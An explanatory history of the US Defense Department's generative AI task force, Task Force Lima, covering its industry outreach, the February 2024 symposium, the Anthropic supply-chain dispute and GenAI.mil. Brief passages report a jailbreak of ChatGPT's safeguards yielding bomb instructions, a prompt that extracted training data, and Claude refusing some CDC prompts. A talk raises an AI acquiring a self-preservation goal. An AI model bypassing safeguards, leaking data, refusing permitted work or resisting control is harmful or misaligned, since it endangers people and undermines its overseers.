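# Task Force Lima's industry engagement and the Advantage DoD 2024 symposium

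## Why did Task Force Lima turn to companies and universities, and what did it ask them?

Task Force Lima was the generative AI working group of the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025). Generative AI produces text, code, images or other media. The task force ran from August 2023 to December 2024 inside the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of data and AI across the department. It focused mainly on large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply to prompts. ChatGPT, the best-known LLM product, had come out in November 2022, and the department had to decide whether its staff should use such tools, for what purposes, and with what safeguards.

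### A small team with a deadline

On 10 August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the task force's founding memorandum, *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Department of Defense, 2023). She told the task force to develop, evaluate, recommend and monitor generative AI across the department. It could draft guidance and recommend policy, but other bodies made the decisions, and its findings went first to a working council on responsible AI. Hicks also made it responsible for coordinating the department's dealings with industry and universities on generative AI. The CDAO (2023) announced at the launch that both groups would take part as subject matter experts.

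Navy Capt. M. Xavier Lugo, a supply officer with degrees in mechanical engineering and operations research, commanded Task Force Lima. In his previous post, he worked on modernizing the Navy's logistics software. He met often with Craig Martell, who led the CDAO until spring 2024 and had earlier run machine learning at Lyft. Lugo had a core team of roughly 15 people. He told DefenseScoop that close to 500 others around the department helped as a secondary duty, with very different degrees of commitment (*Inside Task Force Lima’s exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*).

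Hicks gave the team 18 months. Lugo later defended the short deadline in a public discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Without a deadline, he said, the department would have gotten sidetracked and studied the problem forever (CSIS, *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD*, transcript, 2024).

Lugo divided the work into three phases. In the "learn" phase, the team took stock of what military units wanted from generative AI and what industry could supply. In the "accelerate" phase, it would join and assist projects already under way. In the "guide" phase, it would turn the results into risk assessments, test methods and policy recommendations. In autumn 2023 Lugo described a sequence in which each phase fed the next, but by March 2024 he was describing lines of effort that ran at the same time. Some guidance was needed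 before the work ended, and by November 2023 the task force had drafted interim rules. Their two main points were that existing regulations still applied and that a human remained accountable for whatever a model generated.

The task force ended before its term was up. In December 2024, 16 months after it began, the CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) recommended closing it as a separate unit and passing its work to other offices.

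### Why the CDAO needed outsiders

The basic reason, Lugo said on the day of the first industry event, was that the CDAO was not a research organization. "We’re not here to build models," he said in DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima chief gives first look at DOD’s vision* (2023). "We’re here to operationalize them." He had not decided whether the department should ever commission its own models. At the time, units were running existing models in environments cut off from the public internet, and a few had adapted such models to a particular task using the department's data.

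This left the department dependent on outside engineers. If a commercial model had a defect, the CDAO could forbid a use or require human review, but it would have had difficulty repairing the model. Lugo therefore told companies and academics that they had done well in developing the technology, but that some gaps remained and the department would find more uses for it if they closed them.

His main example was hallucination, meaning false information that a model presents as fact. He wanted to know how to measure it and protect against it. He was open to a better model, a larger system around the model that catches errors, or a working procedure that limits the damage. This breadth was sensible, since a firm with no model of its own could still offer either of the last two. In its closing summary of the task force's work, the CDAO still listed hallucinations among the technical limits on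 deployment, together with security vulnerabilities, models' lack of explainability and the weakness of available test methods.

When Hicks presented the Department of Defense's new AI strategy to the press on 2 November 2023, she said that most commercial systems built on LLMs "aren’t yet technically mature enough to comply with our DOD ethical AI principles". Those principles, which date from 2020, require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. DefenseScoop published her remarks, and the department's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023) covers the event.

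In the same answer, she said that the department had found more than 180 instances where generative AI could add value. These use cases, or specific jobs for which a unit or office wanted the technology, included debugging software, assessing battle damage faster, and summarizing open and classified texts in a way that a reader can verify. Lugo gave a more modest example, a tool that answers questions about personnel procedures using the military's many policy documents.

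The two halves of Hicks's answer fit together because she was ruling out most commercial products for operational use as they stood, and the 180 instances came with the condition of human oversight. Units had submitted the use cases in response to an internal call, so the count measures demand, not whether a model could do any of these jobs well. It grew to 184 by the end of November 2023 and close to 230 by March 2024, with submissions from junior enlisted personnel as well as Strategic Command.

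The department's practice has since moved far from Hicks's caution. In December 2025 it unveiled GenAI.mil, a portal meant to bring commercial models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that Google's Gemini came first and that versions of Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT followed on 31 August 2026. A month later the portal had more than 2 million users in one week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

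Models improved greatly in those three years, so wide use in 2026 does not make Hicks wrong about 2023. That use also does not fully answer her objection. The clearance that Vincent describes for the three products, Impact Level 5, covers the safe storage and processing of sensitive unclassified data, not whether a model gets its facts right.

### Four requests in three months

The outreach began with a request for information (RFI), a public notice in which an agency asks outsiders for facts and ideas without offering a contract. The CDAO published it on 6 September 2023 and accepted responses until 9 October. (DefenseScoop gave the deadline as 8 October, but the task force's slides give the 9th.) According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the CDAO asked organizations whether they had a framework for classifying the threats and vulnerabilities of LLMs, and asked them to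 explain each threat and its risks. It also asked for new ways to assure the accuracy, privacy and robustness of pre-trained models and to reduce computing time and cost. Edwards (2023), in *CDAO Solicits Information on Generative AI*, reports that the CDAO also asked about ways to detect or reduce threats to users and to fit a model's output into work that depends on human judgment.

The CDAO wrote in the notice that it would use the answers only for information and planning. It did not intend to award a contract or pay for the answers.

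The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Agency (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, had asked some of these questions a few weeks earlier in an RFI on intelligence analysts' use of LLMs. Burgan, in MeriTalk, lists the RFI's four subjects, two of which match the CDAO's questions almost word for word: frameworks for classifying LLM threats, and novel methods to detect or mitigate threats to users. IARPA also wanted ways to quantify confidence in a model's output, while the CDAO asked about computing costs and daily workflows. The overlap suggests that the CDAO started more from a general list of worries about LLMs than from the particular jobs that military units had proposed.

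While the RFI was still open, the task force held its Industry Challenge Day on 27 September. Lugo's team presented the gaps it wanted companies and academics to work on, including hallucination, and invited white papers in response. It hoped to pursue the better ideas through Tradewinds, the CDAO's channel for finding and buying AI products. Lugo noticed afterwards that the audience extended well beyond the familiar AI companies. He told DefenseScoop that few firms made models but many wanted to integrate them, including some that had a background in data systems but were not known for generative AI. He saw this as a good sign because it widened the pool of people working on the department's problems. It also meant that many attendees would depend on models made by others, as the department did.

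The third occasion, a procurement forum in Arlington, Virginia, on 30 November, was more openly commercial. The CDAO held it to explain what it planned to buy in 2024. The CDAO (2023) addressed the registration notice to business development and program management executives, and mentioned in it that the office's budget had doubled within a year. By 6 November there were more applicants than seats. *Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office Procurement Forum*, an account of the day on the Tradewinds site, puts the number who expressed interest at over 600. From these, the organizers chose a mix of large and small organizations, some already known to the office and some new to it.

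Task Force Lima was only one subject on the program, but its presentation, the CDAO's *Task Force Lima 101* (2023), gave companies a more concrete example than the RFI had. In it, an imaginary lieutenant colonel has too little time to update an operation plan, a huge document with many annexes. His colleagues use an LLM to scan the old papers and bring in current data. A logistics officer then questions the model about fuel consumption under the preferred course of action, and the model drafts summaries with citations to the source documents. Human planners check the result closely. The team also named risks, such as output that contradicts military doctrine, data that the model misinterprets, and planners who assume that the model knows its subject. Companies could see from this example that the department would want to measure the model's speed, its accuracy on doctrine, and whether the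 planning group worked better with it.

Companies at the forum also learned of a way to sell to the department. A firm could submit a five-minute video to the Tradewinds marketplace, and if reviewers judged its product "awardable", anyone in the department could buy it without starting a new competition.

Responses to the last request of the year were due on 7 December, a week after the forum. The CDAO wanted ideas for a maturity model, a scale that rates how capable and reliable an LLM is so that the department can match it to a use case. In effect, the department was asking companies to help write the test their own products would have to pass. According to *DOD CDAO Open Call for Large Language Model Maturity Model Ideas*, a reprint of the notice on the trade site OrangeSlices AI, a good answer would earn a central place in the LLM sessions of the Advantage DoD symposium in February 2024.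 William Streilein, the office's chief technology officer, told companies at the forum in *Accelerating AI Adoption for DoD Decision Advantage* that such a scale should also show where LLMs must improve before a given mission could use them.

### Who answered

On the day of the forum, the task force counted 266 industry contacts from 122 companies and 27 academic contacts from 12 institutions. It also had 491 contacts inside the department, six elsewhere in American government, and four in Britain and Australia. Industry contacts outnumbered academic ones by about ten to one, which probably influenced the kind of advice the team heard.

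Other figures do not agree. Earlier in November, Lugo told DefenseScoop that the RFI had drawn more than 120 responses, but the CDAO's slide for 30 November listed 103 white papers under the RFI. Late responses cannot explain the gap, because the lower count is the later one. Perhaps some responses did not count as white papers, or Lugo was including replies from Challenge Day, but neither he nor the CDAO gave an explanation. On Challenge Day, DefenseScoop reported that more than 220 people had registered, and it later reported that nearly 250 had attended. Late registrations or the presence of government staff could easily account for that difference.

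### What a buyer can learn from sellers

Almost everyone who answered from industry had something to sell, or hoped to soon, but their answers could still be useful. An RFI is an easy way to find out which products exist, which firms are interested and what approaches they are trying. The department can also check some of the answers without trusting the sender. For example, if a company describes a way of attacking an LLM, the department's engineers can try it.

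In March 2024, Lugo told an audience at CSIS that the department was only a week or two behind the state of the technology because companies were so forthcoming about what was coming next. This estimate is hard to assess because the department was relying on firms that chose what to disclose, and it had no obvious way to notice what they left out. Lugo also said that companies tended to arrive with a tool and ask whether the department had a use for it. That is natural for a seller, but a buyer needs to start with the job and ask whether any tool can do it well enough.

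The RFI could not establish whether a method worked. The CDAO asked for "novel methods" of assuring accuracy, and a respondent could describe one confidently without running it on military data or reporting how often it failed. Because no contract followed, respondents risked nothing by making a weak claim, while a strong one might be remembered when money became available. The office seems to have asked for stronger evidence in June 2024, when it issued another RFI, on testing and assuring generative AI, again with no contract attached. Perez, also of MeriTalk, reported that respondents now had to support each gap they identified with evidence of shortcomings. That the office needed a second round on this subject also indicates that the first had not settled how to test these models.

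Lugo was aware that closeness to industry might look like favoritism. He told DefenseScoop that the task force could work with companies and still be neutral between them and between technologies, and that this neutrality kept it "an honest broker". This addressed the concern that the team might steer the department toward a particular supplier, but not the interest all the suppliers shared in having the department buy generative AI at all. Lugo's better defense on that point was his statement in September 2023 that the department had not made up its mind and would not do so without experiments.

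Some experiments did follow, and Col. Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran a series of military trials for the CDAO, described one at the CSIS event. Staff from several combatant commands had to recommend, at short notice, how to move supplies. Some had a generative AI tool that showed its sources so that they could check for hallucinations, and the others worked without it. A side-by-side trial like this can give a buyer information that a vendor's white paper cannot, but Strohmeyer gave no figures for how the two groups compared.

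## Who took part in the February 2024 symposium, and on what terms would companies' models be used?

Strohmeyer had presented his experiments a few weeks earlier at Advantage DoD 2024, a symposium for the department's officials, suppliers and researchers. The CDAO held it at the Washington Hilton from 20 to 22 February 2024, and about 100 vendors took part. A classified session followed on 23 February, so some reports describe a three-day event and others a four-day one. According to the CDAO's *Announcing Advantage DoD 2024*, the classified session was for discussing the technology in more depth and what adversaries could do. The Washington Times (2024) reported beforehand that it would take place in Virginia, with briefings from the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

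Task Force Lima and LLMs had their own track on all three public days, alongside tracks on acquisition, data, responsible AI and staffing. The CDAO's event page, *Advantage DoD 2024* (2024), lists determining viable uses of LLMs for the department and industry as the first aim. Amazon and Microsoft were due to join the task force's panels. Contractors also gave some of the talks on how to judge AI. The CDAO's record of the event (2024) lists Heather MacDonald of the consulting firm Deloitte as the speaker on tools for responsible AI, and Ashley Gray of the engineering contractor Parsons as the speaker on maturity models.

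Martell admitted to the audience that the military had not fully explained its AI problems or the solutions it wanted, The Washington Times (2024) reported on the second day. Lugo's later remark about tools in search of a use therefore reflects less badly on the companies, because a company that does not know what the military needs can only offer what it already has.

### What the companies and officers brought

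OpenAI's Matthew Knight gave an example from intelligence work in which GPT-4, then the company's leading model, interpreted the slang that Russian hackers use among themselves. The task suits an LLM because an analyst can check the model's interpretation against other evidence before anyone acts on it. However, this is a single success chosen by the developer, and it does not show how often the model misreads such messages.

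Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the military, called chat a "dead end". He wanted software developers, not users, to write the prompts, and the model to work inside a program built for a particular job. There is a good argument for this, since a blank chat window leaves a busy officer to work out what to ask and whether to believe the answer. Palantir would also benefit commercially from this approach because it makes that kind of product.

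Chat has done better than Sankar expected, at least in office work. The department advertised "a familiar commercial experience" in its press release for ChatGPT Mil, the version of ChatGPT on the GenAI.mil portal, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI presented ChatGPT Mil as a way to make unclassified work more efficient. But models can now use other software and carry out a series of steps without a new prompt for each, which is closer to what Sankar wanted.

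Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, warned against using models for the wrong jobs. His company had just won a contract to help the department test LLMs, so he had a commercial interest in that warning too. Rachael Martin, who ran Maven, the department's program for analyzing imagery with AI, said that learning from the internet does not by itself prepare models for satellite imagery. A model's fluency on everyday subjects is therefore weak evidence that it can identify a vehicle from above.

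Representatives of Britain, the South Korean army and Singapore were due to appear on a panel about responsible military AI, which the organizers said would cover risks as well as adoption. These countries' forces work with American ones and may have to rely on information that an American model has processed.

### Evidence from researchers

Shannon Gallagher of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had tested LLMs on the kind of question an intelligence analyst might ask. In what she called the "balloon test", her team asked models to describe the Chinese surveillance balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023. The answers varied widely, and some were biased or useless.

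Gallagher had been studying such uses for the intelligence agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sponsored her institute's Mayflower Project from May to September 2023, after the White House asked it to look into LLMs. She and Rachel Dzombak later discussed the findings on a Software Engineering Institute podcast.

The balloon test is better as a demonstration than as a measurement because it concerned a single, recent event. A model whose training data ended before February 2023 could not have known about the balloon, so a bad answer might reflect missing information, a bias in what the model had learned, or both. Supplying the model with current reports can fix the first problem but may not fix the second. The test did show that a model without the facts would often produce an answer anyway, and an analyst in a hurry might not notice.

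Nathan VanHoudnos, also of Carnegie Mellon, spoke about adversarial attacks, which use inputs deliberately designed to make a model misbehave. These attacks are a different problem from hallucination, because a model that does well in ordinary use can still fail when an opponent looks for its weak points, and a military has opponents with the time and money to do so. The Washington Times noted in its preview that a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency program had already bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and obtained bomb-making instructions.

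The longest list of open problems came from an Army researcher, Celso de Melo (2024), in *Research Challenges for Large Pre-Trained Models*. He began by explaining that the department had trained a separate model for each task on examples that people had labeled, but could now use military data to adapt one large model that had already learned from unlabeled text, images and other data. He named eleven areas for research, including hallucinations, benchmarks, and the combination of language with images, sound and three-dimensional signals.

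One of these was use in the field, where a unit may have little computing power and a poor connection. De Melo suggested distillation, which uses a large model to train a small one. In his example, researchers used GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to produce training material for a model with about 400 million. The small model did better than GPT-3 at common-sense reasoning about cause and effect. That was one narrow task, though, and a unit that needed help with several would have to test a small model on each.

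De Melo also covered the safety of AI much more capable than the models of 2024. He defined misalignment as a mismatch between what an AI does and what people intend, and asked how to keep control of a system that unexpectedly acquired the goal of preserving itself. Crediting the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, he argued that powerful AI needs democratic governance and that no single company or government should gain too much power over it.

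He had a proposal for reducing the department's dependence on companies. An independent research system, he argued, would need computing at four levels:

| Level | Nvidia H100 chips |
|---|---|
| Research team | 40 |
| Military laboratory or university | 10,000 |
| National center | 100,000 |
| International center | 1 million |

De Melo compared the investment at the top level to the Large Hadron Collider, which he put at about $5 billion. This comparison understated the cost. An H100 cost roughly $25,000 or more at the time, so a million of them would have cost at least $25 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. The department came to depend instead on models that companies owned, used on whatever terms the two sides could agree on.

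### Speed and the race with China

Officials gave two reasons for adopting AI quickly. Hicks spoke at the symposium about competition with China, the usual reason in Washington. At a defense technology meeting in Silicon Valley the week before, Adm. Samuel Paparo said the military should never send a person to do something dangerous that a machine could do.

Jon Wolfsthal, an arms control specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, criticized the idea of racing China. The officials were right that delay has disadvantages, and a slower American program would not force China to slow down. But a rival's progress does not make a model accurate enough for a particular job, and there is no advantage in being first to field one that isn't. Similarly, Paparo's argument supports replacing people only where the machine can do the work, and it applies much better to clearing mines than to summarizing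 intelligence.

### Did the department need a developer's consent?

In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or harm people. The change let the company continue working with the department, but it did not settle what would happen if an officer wanted to use a commercial model in a way its developer objected to.

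On stage, Lugo assured the audience that the department would not use a model against its developer's wishes. The assurance was natural, since he needed the companies' cooperation, but his task force had no power to bind the department and closed ten months later.

The question became more pressing in 2025, when the CDAO signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Outside critics doubted whether the models were suitable at all. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization, said that proper testing usually takes much longer than these contracts allow. Her colleague Sarah Myers West objected to the military use of models whose training data may include personal information.

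The dispute that followed was over which uses of its model, Claude, Anthropic would permit. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed the department more than it allowed ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

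Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company's objection on surveillance was partly legal, because AI made possible things that existing law had not been written to address. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, wanted "any lawful use" in every AI contract and said that no company would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, his under secretary for research, said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either prohibition. A commander in the middle of an operation could reasonably find that unacceptable.

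The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said that it had no interest in the mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the restrictions on these two uses would have had little practical effect on the department. The parties disagreed about who would decide in doubtful cases. Parnell treated the law as sufficient protection, while Anthropic thought that the law had gaps.

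On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The second threat, which the department did not carry out, was the opposite of Lugo's assurance. When the deadline came, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March.

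It is hard for an outsider to tell whether the department ever literally broke Lugo's promise by using Claude for something Anthropic had forbidden. The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its terms, so a developer in its position has to take the customer's word.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue in her court concerns sabotage by an adversary, and the department had no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything. Once Claude was on the department's systems, the company could not alter it or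 shut it down. Lin did not dispute that the department could choose another supplier.

Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued for the department's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses.

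The federal appeals court in Washington came closer to this view. On 25 September it voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas in the majority, had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

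Lin's finding that Anthropic could not access a deployed model does not fully answer Katsas, because a model can refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. Claude did so in 2025, when it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. However, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The department also conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Unpredictability is a weak reason to single out one supplier, though it is a good reason to test every supplier's model before relying on it.

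Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. Unless the ruling is overturned, a developer may still refuse a use it considers unsafe, but the department may treat the refusal as grounds for excluding the company from its supply chain.

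## What did Martell, Lugo and other officials say about readiness and risk, and how has it held up?

Martell doubted that LLMs were ready for many military jobs, regardless of which uses their developers allowed. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, the day after Hicks founded the task force, he said that people are "duped by fluency" and mistake a model that writes well for one that reasons. VentureBeat reported his argument that a soldier who asks an LLM how to connect two pieces of equipment needs answers that are right 99.999% of the time, because a wrong one could cause an explosion.

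### Martell's case for caution

Martell opened the symposium by asking the audience to imagine commanders who wait ten minutes for an update on their situation instead of a day or two, according to Defence Leaders' *Pentagon Official Lays Out DOD Vision for AI* (2024). But he also complained that people wanted to be "data-driven" so badly that they were "willing to believe in magic", as *Pentagon explores military uses of large language models* (Dou, Tiku and De Vynck, 2024) reported. He was speaking of data in general. A month later, he told Congress that military information arrives in a thousand formats, that people have to label it before a model can learn what to detect, and that the work can take up all the time of the staff closest to the fighting.

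After admitting that the department had not explained its needs ("We were too quiet"), Martell told developers, "We really need your help." He promised to give them access to government data within a year and to let them sit beside the people who would use their tools, The Washington Times reported. Letting developers work alongside users was a better remedy than another request for white papers, because a developer who watches a logistics officer at work can see which answers the officer has to look up again.

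Martell was not convinced that the department should rely on its own models. He thought it more efficient to pay companies, which he expected to stay at the cutting edge. His view has held up for general office work. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, recalled in September 2026 that only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began, with "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that commercial models have since reached 1.7 million people. But one defense official said in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) that people were "furious" because the new commercial portal could do less than NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot that was being phased out.

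On the last public day of the symposium, Martell told reporters, "I don't think we should ship things that we don't know how to evaluate" (*Heres how the military might use AI LLMs like ChatGPT*, 2024). Taken literally, this would have ruled out most uses of LLMs at the time, since his office was still asking companies how to evaluate them. It is also hard to reconcile with his statement to Congress that his office practiced "fielding to learn" (Martell, *Statement for the Record*, 2024). The two are compatible only if the first users are few and know they are in a trial.

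### Why checking was the main problem

On 22 March 2024, shortly before he left the department, Martell warned a House subcommittee that "it takes a very high cognitive load to validate the output". Washington Technology's *Pentagon’s outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks* (2024) covers the hearing.

An LLM writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones, so readers can't detect errors from the wording. Martell had pointed out at DEF CON that people often turn to a model because they lack expertise, which means they can't spot the mistakes from memory. They have to look up each claim, which a tired officer may not do. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but an officer has no similarly quick way to check thirty paragraphs about an unfamiliar army. Martell said that he was "very uncomfortable" with any output that was difficult to validate.

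This argument still applies if models make fewer errors than they did in 2024. Martell told the subcommittee that, according to some research, hallucination would never go away entirely, and where a single error can be fatal, someone still has to find it. Better models do weaken the argument for ordinary jobs, because the department tolerates mistakes from human clerks and a model that makes fewer hardly needs closer supervision, but people also tend to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right.

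Software can do some of the checking, for example by comparing each statement with a source document. Martell called for automatic validation in his DEF CON talk, according to The Decoder's *Top Pentagon official warns against use of generative AI in military*. The department would also have to test the checking software.

He also told Congress that the department would have to keep testing and retraining its models as conditions changed. He wished the department had gotten further in his two years, and said measuring the value of models over time would be the biggest task for his successor, Radha Plumb.

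### Lugo's case for trying things out

Lugo took hallucination just as seriously. He called it "the number one challenge to industry" and said it was unclear whether anyone could fix it, Dou and colleagues reported. But his job was to find uses for the technology, and he considered reliable summaries crucial because officers in a busy operation receive far more information than they can read.

His own example shows how difficult reliability is. He said in Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’* that an LLM could spare staff from reading all their email, until the summary left out the one message that told the reader to be at a meeting with the boss. A reader could check every sentence of such a summary against its source and find no error, and would have to read all the emails to be sure nothing was missing. Summarizing is therefore one of the hardest uses to check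 in Martell's sense, although Lugo considered it one of the most valuable. A unit could reduce the risk by first testing the model on mailboxes in which people had already marked the important messages.

Martell wanted to know how to evaluate a tool before he released it, while Lugo put more faith in experience. Lugo said users would become comfortable with the technology only by using it, and that this was also "the only way that we're going to learn the limits". He was right that no test can anticipate every question a user will ask, but use reveals only the mistakes that someone notices. The officer who misses the meeting will soon hear about it, but a planner may never learn that a convoy was late because their summary omitted a damaged bridge.

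Lugo also wanted to see how the technology could work in the background without people knowing it was there. That is harmless for correcting spelling, but for anything more important it conflicts with his own approach, because people who do not know they are using a model cannot learn its limits.

He estimated that in about 60% of the use cases, or roughly 110 of those on the list at the time, people were asking only for a chatbot. This complicated the task force's plan to match models to particular jobs, because people use a chatbot for many different jobs. It also meant that one general tool could meet much of the demand.

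Asked whether LLMs could control autonomous weapons such as armed drones, Lugo avoided a direct answer, citing the need to protect sensitive information. He said that drones were among the machines that could take orders from AI models, and he called "plain language talking to machines" the most basic use case. Turning a spoken order into a command is a smaller task than choosing a target, but a misunderstood order can do harm before anyone can correct it. A drone could repeat the order and wait for confirmation, though that would slow it somewhat.

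### Other officials on speed and safety

Hicks's keynote on 21 February was more upbeat than her warning three months earlier about the immaturity of commercial products. "We need speed and safety," she said, and she denied that the United States was in an AI arms race (Clark, 2024, *Hicks Announces Delivery of Initial CJADC2 Capability*). As evidence of speed, she cited the first version of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which brings together data and software from across the armed forces to help commanders make decisions. Teams of military users and engineers had delivered it in six months. She called it reliable, but outsiders could not judge this because she kept its location and purpose secret. Quick delivery of a command system is also weak evidence that LLMs were ready.

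Hicks agreed with Martell about who should build the technology. She said in AFCEA's *CJADC2 Deployment Confirmed, Details Classified* that commercial companies now did "the lion's share of innovation", and that the department's budgeting practices still dated from the 1960s, when defense money led innovation.

Two officers from allied countries described opposite risks. Lt. Col. Kangmin Kim of the South Korean army warned of catastrophic accidents and of attacks on AI systems. He wanted evaluation of AI weapons to begin during development and asked the Americans to settle who would be accountable for an accident. Commodore Rachel Singleton, the head of Britain's Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, worried about delay. She said Britain felt compelled to develop an internal LLM quickly because staff might otherwise put sensitive information into commercial ones.

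Singleton's point is a good objection to Martell's rule. If the department withholds an official chatbot until it knows how to evaluate one, its staff can use an unofficial one in a browser. DefenseScoop reported in 2025 that some American personnel had done administrative work with public models before the department gave them its own. The objection applies only to office work, because weapons systems have no public substitute.

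### What the task force concluded

In its December 2024 summary of the task force's work, the CDAO drew on both men's views. It accepted that the technology would never be perfect and wanted leaders to use generative AI only in suitable situations. It also called for more pilots, quickly, with embedded test and evaluation teams. This combination is sensible because a unit can learn through use while specialists look for mistakes its members would miss. But the public summary contains no error rates or results from individual pilots, so it does not establish which uses had worked.

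Lack of explainability, one of the technical limits on the CDAO's list, adds to Martell's problem. If users cannot get a reliable explanation of how a model reached an answer, they have to check the answer itself. The list also included security. In November 2023, researchers made ChatGPT reveal some of its training data by asking it to repeat the word "poem" forever. OpenAI fixed that fault, but a similar one in a model trained on military data could expose secrets. The CDAO also worried about leaks by the department's own employees, and recommended expanding secure tools such as NIPRGPT to give employees less reason to use commercial ones. Singleton had made the same argument.

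Other obstacles had little to do with the models' accuracy. Even the most advanced pilots were short of computing power. The department's purchasing procedures were designed for hardware, but LLMs need continuous testing and maintenance after delivery. Its approval process for networks could not keep up with new security threats.

The CDAO advised the department to use commercial products and talent, and to do its own research only where these were not good enough for military tasks. Martell held this position, and the department has largely followed it. Computing power remains scarce. In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said, "We don’t have the capacity." He wanted models sized for each job, partly to reduce the cost of running them.

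When the task force closed, the CDAO divided its work among permanent offices. The CDAO kept the job of following new test methods, with support from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees weapons testing. That office then lost many of its civilian staff under a May 2025 directive, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The cuts included people who assessed individual weapon programs, and made it less likely that the office could also take on a new and difficult subject.

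The pilots went to a new AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which the CDAO runs with the Defense Innovation Unit, the department's office for adopting commercial technology. The CDAO's web page *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* lists pilot areas drawn from Task Force Lima's work, ranging from personnel, finance and legal analysis to intelligence, cyber operations and weapons development. The list also includes uncrewed and autonomous systems, which Lugo had been reluctant to discuss. The page gives no results, so it is better evidence of the department's intentions than of what LLMs can do.

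### From pilots to a tool for everyone

GenAI.mil went much further than a pilot. On 9 December 2025, staff across the department logged in to a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI", and staff in one Army office wondered whether their computers had been hacked. Hegseth told every member of the department to start using the portal immediately. Michael, whose office was responsible for the portal, later said the rules on generative AI had been unclear, "so we just blew through that", according to DefenseScoop (2026).

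Adoption was fast, but officials gave conflicting figures. In June 2026 Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. In September Mazol said that 1.7 million had used the portal and that about half a million of them seemed to use it nearly every day, so Michael was probably counting everyone who had tried it. Graham's higher figure, more than 2 million users in a single week, appeared a day after Mazol's. Mazol and Graham may have been counting different things. On any of these figures, Lugo was right about the demand for a general chatbot, although Hegseth's order to log in must account for some of the use.

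The first users had mixed experiences. An infantry corporal wrote standard procedures with the tool and found that it covered points he had not considered, though he warned others to check everything. A reservist got acceptable 60-day training plans that lacked the proper doctrinal terms. Both men knew the subject well enough to judge the result, and Martell's argument is weakest for such users. A few people's impressions from the first days cannot establish how often the portal was wrong.

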